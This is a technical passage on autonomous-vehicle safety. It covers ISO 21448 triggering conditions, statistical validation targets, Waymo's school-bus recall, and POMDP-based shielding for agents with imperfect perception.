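To follow the procedure through an example, suppose a lorry with a white trailer is crossing a main road as a car approaches with the setting sun behind it. The sun shines straight onto the trailer's side. The car's camera sets its exposure for the dark road surface, so the trailer and the sky above it both reach the brightest value the camera can record. The edge between them disappears, and the detector reports an empty road. Something similar happened in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot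 nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

### Why the missed trailer is not a fault

The older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, or protection against faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers work out what could happen if a part fails. They rate each danger by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Dangers with worse ratings require stricter safeguards. For instance, if the camera's cable breaks, the car has to detect the missing signal and warn the driver.

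In the trailer example, nothing broke. The camera's output met its specifications, and the detector ran the calculation it had learned in training. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes more generally that a car can fully satisfy ISO 26262 and still cause accidents if the logic of its behaviour is wrong.

The miss can be called a design fault, and ISO (2022), the international standards body, accepts that reading in ISO 21448, its standard on SOTIF. But the methods in ISO 26262 are meant to find departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe. A learned detector often has no precise specification to depart from, because nobody has written a complete definition of what a vehicle looks like. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), ISO 26262 does not yet cover such weaknesses in AI components well enough, while ISO 21448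 explicitly includes them.

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a gap in a system's specification or performance. It stays harmless until a triggering condition, such as low sun, makes the system behave dangerously. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from such gaps. The 2022 edition of the standard applies to every level of driving automation, whereas its 2019 predecessor was written for driver assistance.

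### From the specification to the trigger

Suppose a carmaker is developing a system that drives hands-free on main roads under the driver's supervision. The engineers first specify what the system does and the conditions in which it may operate, here dry daylight at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h). With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking of the earlier examples, the car needs 57 metres to stop at that speed. The specification therefore requires the system to detect any vehicle across its lane from at least 80 metres away.

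Next they look for dangerous behaviour by the car as a whole, such as failing to brake for a vehicle across its lane. (ISO uses "hazard" for the danger created by the car's own behaviour, but here the hazard is still the trailer.) They estimate how severe the harm could be and set an acceptance criterion, which is the highest risk they will tolerate. ISO suggests deriving the criterion from traffic statistics, and this team might set it at one failure to brake per 100 million km. The choice is partly moral, since ISO defines unreasonable risk by what a society finds unacceptable.

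The engineers then ask what could cause the failure. In one method, system-theoretic process analysis, they examine how each of a system's control loops could lead to harm. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes an analysis that produced 103 scenarios, of which 55 could involve a triggering condition. Most of the others came from failures of control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 already covers.

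For the trailer, the team might find an insufficiency of specification, because the specification asked for "vehicles" and the people collecting training images mostly chose vehicles seen from behind. The camera's inability to record very bright and dark areas together is a performance insufficiency. The radar may have one too, if its software discards a large, high object across the road because such objects are usually overhead signs. The triggering condition is the combination of low sun behind the car and a pale trailer seen from the side.

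In a car with only a camera, missing the trailer is enough to keep the car from braking. ISO calls this a single-point insufficiency. If the car fails to brake only when the radar also misses the trailer, it is a multiple-point insufficiency. As with networks that share a camera, the team cannot just multiply the two failure rates, because a radar that discards nearly every crossing trailer adds almost no protection.

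The driver is the last safeguard. ISO gives the example of a car that monitors its driver with a camera. For harm to occur, one triggering condition must cause the driving error, the driver must be inattentive, and another triggering condition must stop the camera from detecting the inattention. Low sun behind the car could create both conditions, because the sun that washes out the trailer may also shine through the rear window into the backward-facing camera.

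### Changing the design

The team can now change the system, restrict its use or hand control to the driver. It could fit a camera that copes better with bright scenes, add side-on trailers to the training data, or let the radar trigger gentle braking on its own. The engineers return to the specification after each change because it can create a new danger, such as the car braking for signs once the radar no longer discards trailers.

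Restricting when the system can operate is quicker than developing a permanent fix. At a latitude of 50° in March or September, the sun takes about an hour to climb 10° above the horizon, so switching the system off when the sun is lower than that would make it unavailable for roughly two hours of daylight a day. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo did something comparable, tightening its weather limits while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

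### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dark trailer crosses at noon, and the car brakes | A pale trailer crosses in low sun, and the car does not brake |
| **Unknown** | A trailer with mirrored sides, which nobody has tested but the car would handle | A combination that nobody has thought of and the car would miss |

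Before the analysis, the pale trailer was in the bottom right-hand cell, among the unknown hazardous scenarios. Once discovered, it moved up to the known ones, and a successful fix moves it left, out of the hazardous column. The purpose of the process is to shrink that column by fixing known scenarios and searching for unknown ones.

A scenario's place in the table depends on the software as well as the road. If a new release changes how the detector weighs contrast, the dark trailer at noon could become hazardous again without anybody noticing. Developers therefore have to repeat old tests after every update.

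### How many clean trials are enough?

Once the team has changed the design, it has to show that the car now detects the trailer. Suppose the car fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely, so the engineers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

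(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials with no failures, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

Suppose the team allots a tenth of its allowance, or one missed trailer per billion km, to pale trailers in low sun. If a car meets such a trailer once every million km, the system can miss at most one in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss, which ISO would call a validation target. On public roads, the car would have to drive 3 billion km to meet that many trailers. On a test track, the team could finish in 125 clear days by running one approach every five minutes during the hour of low sun at each end of the day.

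The saving is very large, but only if the trials are independent and resemble real encounters. If all 3,000 approaches use the same trailer on the same stretch of asphalt, the team learns little about how the car handles other trailers. If the car misses once, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the team needs about 4,700 approaches with only that one miss to reach the same limit as 3,000 with none. If the team changes the software to correct the miss, it should strictly start counting again.

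### Why road testing alone cannot be enough

Track tests only cover scenarios that somebody has thought of. Driving on public roads also exposes a car to unforeseen ones, as often as they normally occur. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far cars would have to drive for their safety record to be convincing (*Driving to safety*, 2016). Their benchmark was the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives their figures for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The last column repeats the calculation for Waymo's pace in 2025, about two million miles a week according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

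| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles | 100 cars | Two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no worse than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 2.6 years |
| Show that a death rate is 20% better than the human one | 5 billion | 225 years | 48 years |
| Measure a death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 85 years |

The 275 million miles comes from setting 3/n equal to the death rate for human drivers and solving for n. That figure is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. The 5 billion is also optimistic. Kalra and Paddock note that a fleet that really was 20% better would have only a 50% chance of proving it over that distance.

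Large robotaxi fleets have made the smallest of these figures, 275 million miles, achievable, which it wasn't in 2016. But a company can only drive that far without a human at the wheel by deploying the cars, so the public takes the risk before the company has the proof. The software also changes along the way. A version that stays in service for 11 weeks at two million miles a week covers 22 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on that version's death rate is 13.6 per 100 million miles, about 12 times the human rate. To combine the records of several versions, a company has to argue that the updates did not make the car worse.

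Less serious events are easier to count. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. A low crash rate is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish how the car handles rare and deadly situations such as the trailer.

### Catalogues, simulation and injected faults

To avoid driving billions of miles, developers assemble catalogues of difficult scenarios and test those directly. Each scenario has settings that testers can vary, such as the height and direction of the sun and the colour and angle of the trailer. Ten settings with ten values each allow ten billion combinations, so testers often choose runs that include every pair of values at least once, which takes about 200 runs. This works well for failures that need one or two unusual circumstances, but the trailer failure occurs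 only when four settings have particular values at the same time. If only one of the ten values will do for each of those settings, a random run has a one in 10,000 chance of including all four, and 200 runs have about a 2% chance.

Simulation lets a team test many more combinations, but the simulated images must have the same flaws as real ones. If the simulator draws the trailer with a crisp edge against the sky, the detector will find it every time. A million runs without a miss would then give an upper limit of three in a million on the failure rate in the simulator, but no useful limit for the road. The team can check the simulator's realism by filming some approaches on the track, recreating them in the simulator and comparing which trailers the detector misses. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS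 Functions*, take an intermediate approach. They use a hardware-in-the-loop platform, which connects real control hardware to a simulated environment, to look for conditions that trigger failures in a collision-avoidance function.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt part of a running system. For ISO 26262 they might cut a cable, and for SOTIF they can paint glare onto recorded images or delete the trailer from the object list for a few seconds. This shows how long the car can fail to detect a hazard and still avoid it. If the trailer comes into view 150 metres ahead and the car needs 57 metres to stop, the car can miss the trailer for 3.7 seconds and still stop in time. Fault injection doesn't measure how often misses that long occur, so the team still needs trials with a real camera.

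Testing each part well also doesn't guarantee that the whole system is tested well. The 2019 version of the standard listed aspects of perception that developers should consider testing, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* notes that it left developers to work out the tests themselves. Tests of a learned detector's outputs are at least fairly direct, unlike tests of its internal representation.

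### Can anyone count the unknown hazards?

A road test without failures can put an upper limit on the total rate of harm. This zero-failure bound covers causes that nobody has imagined, because the test includes crashes from any cause. A clean record does not show how far below that limit the actual risk is. Critics of this approach are right that unknown hazardous scenarios cannot be counted, so a claim to have reduced their number means little.

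The benefit of further searching depends on how the remaining risk is spread across unknown triggering conditions. Suppose these conditions together cause one dangerous event per million miles, and a company drives 100 million miles and fixes every cause it finds. If there are 50 equally common conditions, each will appear twice on average, and the company will find about 86% of them. If there are 10,000, almost all of the 100 events will have different causes, and fixing them all will reduce the rate by about 1%.

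The company can estimate which case it is in from the share of events whose cause has appeared exactly once. In a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, this share estimates the chance that the next event will have a new cause. It would be about 14% with 50 conditions and about 99% with 10,000. So a test programme in which nearly every surprise is new is far from finished, even if surprises are rare.

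The estimate depends on somebody noticing the events. If a car fails to detect a pale trailer but happens to pass behind it, the car will record an uneventful drive on an empty road. Developers can catch some of these cases by fitting test cars with extra sensors or by re-examining recordings with slower, more accurate software, but these checks won't reveal any weakness that the checking equipment shares with the car. New triggering conditions can also appear after testing, for example when a new style of trailer comes into use.

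### Newer standards and the UN rules

Three more recent standards cover parts of this process. ISO 34502, from 2022, gives a framework for choosing test scenarios and separates disturbances to perception from those caused by traffic and those that affect control of the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals most directly with learned components. Under it, developers write safety requirements for the AI component, and specify and check its data. For the trailer, they might require a minimum number of training and test images of pale trailers from the side, with the sun below 10°, though none of these standards specifies the number. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and validation of whole vehicles that drive themselves in at least some conditions, so a learned detector is one component in a larger safety argument.

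ISO is also revising ISO 21448 itself, though the 2022 edition remains in force. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025. The project reached the working draft stage on 3 July 2026. ISO's scope statement for the draft repeats the wording of the 2022 edition, so it does not indicate any change for learned perception.

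These standards are guidance, and governments decide whether to require anything like them. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after deployment. It reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said at a meeting in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

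Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, calls the rules "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Regulators therefore don't have to rewrite them whenever perception software changes, but the rules also don't specify how well a learned detector must spot a pale trailer. The manufacturer has to argue that its detector is good enough, and the authority needs the expertise to find flaws in that argument.

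### Field monitoring and Waymo's school-bus recall

The final step in ISO 21448 begins when customers start using the car. In the trailer example, the car could send the manufacturer a recording whenever its driver brakes hard while the software reports an empty road. A driverless car has no driver whose braking could reveal such mistakes, so its operator has to rely on crashes, complaints and its own analysis of recordings.

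Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how well this can work and where it can fall short. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm had gone back in. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December, the company explained that its software already had a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and needing to move.

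On this account, the cars had responded to the bus, and the error was in the prediction and in the priority between two rules. In SOTIF terms, this is probably an insufficiency of specification. It also shows how an update can turn a known, safe scenario into a hazardous one.

Waymo's monitoring was reasonably quick. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November every affected car had new software, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the behaviour. Media reports also led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. On 24 November, a week after the update was complete, an agency official was still asking Waymo whether it had developed a suitable fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

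The Austin school district recorded another incident on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is hidden from the public. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because someone has to record and pursue an incident for it to lead to a citation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

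The fix may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA's query came almost a year later. If the later period contained four times as many school weeks, an update that prevented 70% of incidents per week would still leave 1.2 later incidents for every earlier one. To judge the fix, outsiders need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed.

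According to the record, the update did not solve the whole problem. Waymo decided on the update on 30 October and began installing it six days later, after what it calls successful validation. Replaying the known incidents would be a sensible way to check that the update fixed the known cause, but it could easily miss a different cause that had not yet produced an incident. Under the same zero-failure bound, showing that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without an error.

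One later incident does not seem to fit Waymo's original explanation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. ISO 21448 covers this kind of remote assistance, so the worker's answer belongs in the safety analysis along with the car's sensors. The software may have been unsure whether the signals were active, or the question may have been a routine check. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it gave its preliminary account in March.

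NHTSA also aims to use its query to find out what caused the incidents that followed the update, Claims Journal reports. Nobody has yet established that perception was the cause. If some of the cars did fail to recognise the bus's signals, giving the rule about staying stopped a higher priority would not have helped, because the software applies that rule only when it detects that the signals are on.

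## Can an agent act safely on a belief about what it cannot see?

An agent that cannot tell whether a hazard is present can still estimate how likely it is and choose an action that is acceptable given that estimate. For example, a car might slow down beside a parked van because it estimates a 5% chance that a pedestrian is behind it. Researchers have proved strong safety guarantees for agents that work this way. However, the guarantees hold only if the agent has a correct model of what could be there and of how its sensors could miss it, and agents with learned perception rarely have such a model.

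### How an agent updates its belief

The usual model for this problem is the POMDP, which has seven parts:

- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of actions
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward or cost of taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- Z(o | s′), the probability that the sensors deliver observation o in state s′
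- b₀, the belief the agent starts with

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent currently assigns to state s. When the agent takes action a, it first predicts where that could lead:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then receives an observation o and applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each state by how likely that state was to produce o:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) b̄(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x) b̄(x)

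The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The second step assumes an observation depends only on the current state, not on whether the sensor made a mistake a moment ago.

Take a dim patch of pavement beside the van, in view of the camera, with a 5% prior chance that a pedestrian is standing there. The detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames and reports one who isn't there in 1%. If nobody moves and the next frame is clear, meaning that the detector reports nothing, the chance of a pedestrian falls to

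0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 1.1%

A second clear frame lowers the chance to about 0.2% if the detector's misses are independent from frame to frame. If the van would fully hide the pedestrian, clear frames provide no information, as when the Cruise car's own body blocked its view. The chance then stays at 5%, and software that still applied the 20% miss rate would underestimate it by a factor of more than 20 after two frames.

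### When misses come in runs

Misses are often correlated across frames. Suppose the detector cannot detect one pedestrian in ten at all, perhaps because of a dark coat, and misses the others in about 11% of frames. Its average miss rate is still 20%, but repeated frames without a detection are now much weaker evidence that no pedestrian is there.

| Clear frames | Chance of a pedestrian if misses are independent | If one pedestrian in ten is undetectable | If the van hides the whole space |
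|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.0000006% | 0.5% | 5% |

In the Tempe discussion, a car that counted a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm had to brake whenever the risk was above about 0.1%. Here, if the car treated misses as independent, its estimated risk would fall below that threshold after three frames without a detection. If some pedestrians are undetectable, the risk never falls below 0.5%, no matter how many frames pass, so the car would still have to brake.

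The same thing happens with real detectors. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a lidar-based detector that lost a vehicle for three time steps and then found it again. The detector probably missed the vehicle because it was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. Before the gap, the tracker put the probability that the vehicle existed at 99.9%. Three misses in a row would lower that to 11% if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, but only to 87.5% if misses tended to persist.

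The remedy is to add a hidden yes-or-no variable, "detectable", to each object's state. The detector always misses an object while it is undetectable, and the variable can change from one step to the next. This restores the assumption that an observation depends only on the current state, because the state now includes the cause of the repeated misses. The change notably improved tracking with all three detectors tested on recorded traffic.

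Runs of missed detections matter because software usually tolerates isolated misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 20% chance of a miss, the chance of a run of 14 starting at any given frame would be about one in six billion. But if low sun hides one stopped car in ten for the rest of the approach, such a run would occur in one approach in ten.

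### Three meanings of "safe"

Even when an agent's belief is correct, people can disagree about which actions are safe. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that a pedestrian is about to step out. If the pedestrian does, driving on would hit them, and slowing down would avoid the collision.

In the strictest sense, an action is safe only if it cannot lead to harm from any state the agent considers possible, so the car must slow down. A weaker rule, called a chance constraint, requires the probability of harm to stay below a limit. The car may drive on if the limit is 1% but not if it is 0.1%. The third approach is to minimise the expected loss. If hitting a pedestrian counts as a loss of 1,000 and slowing down as a loss of 3, driving on has an expected loss of 2, so the car drives on.

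A chance constraint on each decision can still allow a large total risk. A car that accepted a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 vans would have a 63% chance of hitting somebody. Planners can instead set a risk budget for the whole trip. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes this as the usual approach in chance-constrained planning. A budget of 1% over 100 vans allows about 0.01% at each, or more at the vans where slowing down would delay the car most and less at the others.

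Expected cost has another weakness: a small chance of a disaster can have little effect on the average. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) proposes replacing the average cost at each step with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst outcomes. In the example, the worst 1% of outcomes for driving on include the whole 0.2% chance of a collision, so their average cost is 200. Slowing down always costs 3, so it is clearly better. The method is easy to adopt because an existing planner needs only a new cost calculation. But someone has to choose what share of outcomes counts as the worst, and that choice largely determines how cautious the car is.

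### Winning regions and shields on a small grid

Most of the strongest guarantees use the strictest meaning. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, illustrate them with a small maze:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | wall | 7 | wall | 8 |
| 9 (trap) | wall | 10 (goal) | wall | 11 (trap) |

A robot in the maze can sense only which neighbouring cells are open. Cells 6, 7 and 8 all open to the north and south, so they look the same to the robot, as the two wings of the burning building did. The robot has a reach-avoid goal: it must reach cell 10 with probability 1 and enter a trap with probability 0. A policy that achieves both is called winning, and a belief is winning if a winning policy exists from it. The winning region is the set of all winning beliefs.

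Software can work out this region backwards from the goal. A robot that knows it is in cell 7 wins by going south. A robot that knows it is in cell 3 wins by going south to cell 7, and one that knows it is elsewhere in the top row wins by first walking to cell 3. If the robot knows only that it is in cell 6, 7 or 8, going south could lead into a trap. Going north leads to cell 1, 3 or 5, and the robot can tell which one it has reached because their openings differ. It can win from any of those cells, so it can also win from its uncertain starting belief.

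A shield allows an action only if every belief the action could lead to is in the winning region. At the start, the shield blocks south and allows north. When the robot later moves down from cell 3 into cell 7, it receives the same observation as before, but the shield now allows south because the robot's history has ruled out the other two cells.

A belief can be losing even if the robot could win from each of its states by knowing which one it was in, as at the junction in the burning building. A shield therefore has to keep the robot from reaching the junction without knowing which wing it is in. But the shield can't make the robot head for the goal, because a robot that walked back and forth along the top row forever would never break the shield's rules.

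### Why tiny probabilities can block an action

In a reach-avoid problem, whether a belief wins depends only on its belief support, the set of states to which it gives a probability above zero. To see why, let p(s) be the probability that some policy enters a trap when it starts from state s. The overall probability of entering a trap is

Σₛ b(s) p(s)

No term in this sum is negative, so the total is zero only if p(s) is zero for every state in the support. Making one of those states more or less likely doesn't affect whether the total is zero unless the state's probability becomes zero. The same argument works for reaching the goal with probability 1.

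With this theorem, designers need to know only that a detector can miss pedestrians, not whether it misses 20% or 40% of them. The theorem also replaces infinitely many beliefs with a finite number of supports, which a computer can search. If a support is winning, every smaller set of states inside it is too, so software can store a winning region compactly.

The disadvantage is that an extremely unlikely state counts as much as a likely one. If the maze robot's belief assigns 99.99% probability to cell 7 and 0.01% to cell 6, the shield still blocks south. This matters little in the maze, since going up to cell 3 and back takes only two extra moves.

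On the street it is much larger. A detector that can miss a pedestrian in one frame can miss them in ten, so no number of clear frames removes the pedestrian from the support of the belief. If misses are independent, the chance that somebody is there after ten clear frames is about six in a billion, yet the shield still prevents the car from passing at normal speed. A designer could add a rule that five clear frames mean the space is empty. The car could then drive normally, but the safety guarantee would depend on a rule that fails for every pedestrian the detector cannot detect.

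### What shields achieved in experiments

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields on agents learning by trial and error in six grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot. The tasks had 37 to 5,976 states, and each shield took 2 to 167 seconds to compute in advance. Agents with a shield never broke the safety rule. Averaged over the six tasks, agents without one broke it in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and another 1,023 times after training.

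The shield also helped agents learn, because they survived long enough to find the goal. In the maze of traps, an agent choosing moves at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps. When the researchers removed the shield suddenly, the agents broke the rule 1,867 times during training and 502 times afterwards. Removing it gradually during training reduced these counts to 27 and 5. Agents seem to learn most, but not all, of what a shield would block.

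Blocking unlikely harm affected performance differently in two of the tasks. In the escape task, the shield mostly ruled out moves that would very rarely have caused a collision, and it barely changed the agent's score. In Refuel, a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy, and the shield sends it back to recharge whenever there is any chance it could become stranded. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover did better by taking that risk.

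An agent can also plan as it goes, simulating possible futures before each move. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, added shields to such a planner. For large models, they divided the state space into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a winning region for each. The table gives results for the largest version of each task, averaged over ten runs. Reaching the target earns 1,000 points, minus penalties along the way.

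| Task | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | Unsafe visits, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Seconds per move, no shield | Seconds per move, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 82 | 1.9 | 0 | 974 | 964 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Refuel | 1,081 | 192.1 | 0 | −199 | 934 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| Rocksample | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 0 | 1,008 | 540 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

In Refuel, the unshielded robot apparently spent most of its time stranded without energy, so the shield greatly improved its score. In Rocksample, the shield reduced the score by nearly half. Sheng and colleagues call the effect on planning time negligible, which seems to understate it for two of these three rows, although the shielded planner still needed less than a second and a half per move.

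Their planner represents a belief by a sample of states rather than a full list, and they acknowledge that the sample can miss an unsafe one. With 10,000 samples, a state whose probability is 0.01% is absent about 37% of the time. The theorem about supports then no longer applies, because the shield checks an incomplete support. None of their test runs exposed this problem, but ten runs per task would probably miss a rare failure.

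Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, also compute shields in parts and allow only the actions that every part permits. For a maze of traps with 257 states, this cut the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. It also produced shields for several tasks that were too large for a single shield, including one with 49,235 states, whose shield took about 77 minutes to compute. Agents with these shields had no violations. During training, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both succeeded in 95%.

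The paper says the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but its table does not support this. Among the models whose sizes the table gives, the largest solved in parts has about five times as many states as the largest solved whole. The table omits the full size of one still larger task. The violation counts for unshielded agents are also identical to those in the 2022 paper, which covered six tasks rather than four, so the researchers probably reused them.

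The zeros in all three sets of experiments are expected, because each simulated world followed the same model that the software used to compute the shield, and the theorem guarantees safety under that condition. The experiments mainly show that computing a shield is practical for models of this size, and how much the shield reduces performance.

### How hard is it to compute a safe policy?

Deciding whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 from a given belief is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case any algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the model. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives this result both for reaching a goal and for staying safe. The policy may also need exponentially large memory. With 37 states, there can be up to 137 billion belief supports, which are the sets of states the agent considers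 possible.

Carr and colleagues nevertheless computed a shield for a 37-state task in two seconds. They used the method of Junges and colleagues, which first finds simple policies and then combines them to build larger winning regions. The method may miss some winning beliefs, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but never less safe. Searching only for policies with a small, fixed memory is an easier problem. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) reports that it is NP-complete. Solving it can therefore still be slow in the worst case, but existing solvers often handle such problems well.

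A weaker guarantee is harder to compute than a guarantee with probability 1. When the number of steps is unlimited, it is undecidable whether some policy can reach a goal with a probability of at least, say, 99%. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every POMDP, even approximately. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes that the problem stays undecidable even for controllers with finite memory. Finding an exactly optimal policy over an unlimited future is also undecidable, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011). The 99% guarantee is harder because it depends on the exact probabilities in a belief, which can take infinitely many values, whereas a guarantee with probability 1 depends only on the finite set of supports.

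These results don't rule out chance constraints in practice, because an agent that plans only 20 steps ahead has a finite number of futures to consider. With four actions and three observations at each step, there are about 4 × 10²¹ futures, so planners sample or approximate, and most lose some of the guarantee by doing so.

### Shields for learned perception

In the experiments so far, the designers knew how the sensors behaved. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested what happens when a learned classifier supplies the observations. Their main example is TaxiNet, in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. The model's 16 states are the 15 combinations of five positions across the runway and three headings, plus a failure state. The perception error rates come from a real neural network.

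The support-based shield of Carr and colleagues had no winning region on TaxiNet, so it blocked nearly every run at the first step. The network confuses so many positions that each reachable support contains states that need conflicting actions. In a noisier version of the maze of traps, the shield left 98–99% of runs with no permitted action. It did well at balancing a pole on a cart, where a single observation almost identifies the state. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a support does not distinguish a state with a probability of 0.49 from one with a probability of 0.0001.

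Their alternative allows an action if the total probability of the states in which it is safe is at least a threshold β, such as 95%. (Belief control barrier functions apply a similar idea to continuous motion.) The threshold requires actual probabilities, which engineers must estimate from limited labelled examples. If the pedestrian detector missed 40 of 200 labelled pedestrians, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 26%. After one clear frame, the chance of a pedestrian is between 0.8% and 1.4%. Scarbro and Mangal's strictest shield tracks this whole range and checks an action against the worst belief in it.

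On TaxiNet, this shield let the aircraft leave its safe limits in 25.5% of runs and left it stuck in another 21.5%. A simpler shield that used only the best estimate of the error rates failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%. On the maze of traps, the strict shield reduced failures from 16% to 6%, but 80% of runs got stuck. It was also too slow to use on models with 82 and 344 states. Allowing for uncertain error rates therefore improves safety, but safety was low to begin with, and no shield can make up for a classifier this unreliable.

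The guarantee also weakens quickly over time. In these tests, the guarantee was that the agent would stay safe for H steps with a probability of at least βᴴ, which is 36% when β is 95% and H is 20. At that setting, the aircraft stayed safe in 66% of runs when the error rates varied at random within their ranges. A car that made ten decisions a second with β at 99.9% would have a guarantee of only 55% after one minute.

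In the earlier paper *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) had the classifier output a set of states, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. In the later TaxiNet comparison, the high-confidence version of this shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck system could abort or hand over to a person. An aircraft taxiing slowly can probably do that, but a car on a motorway cannot stop at once, so its shield must always leave it a way to stop.

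### When the model is wrong

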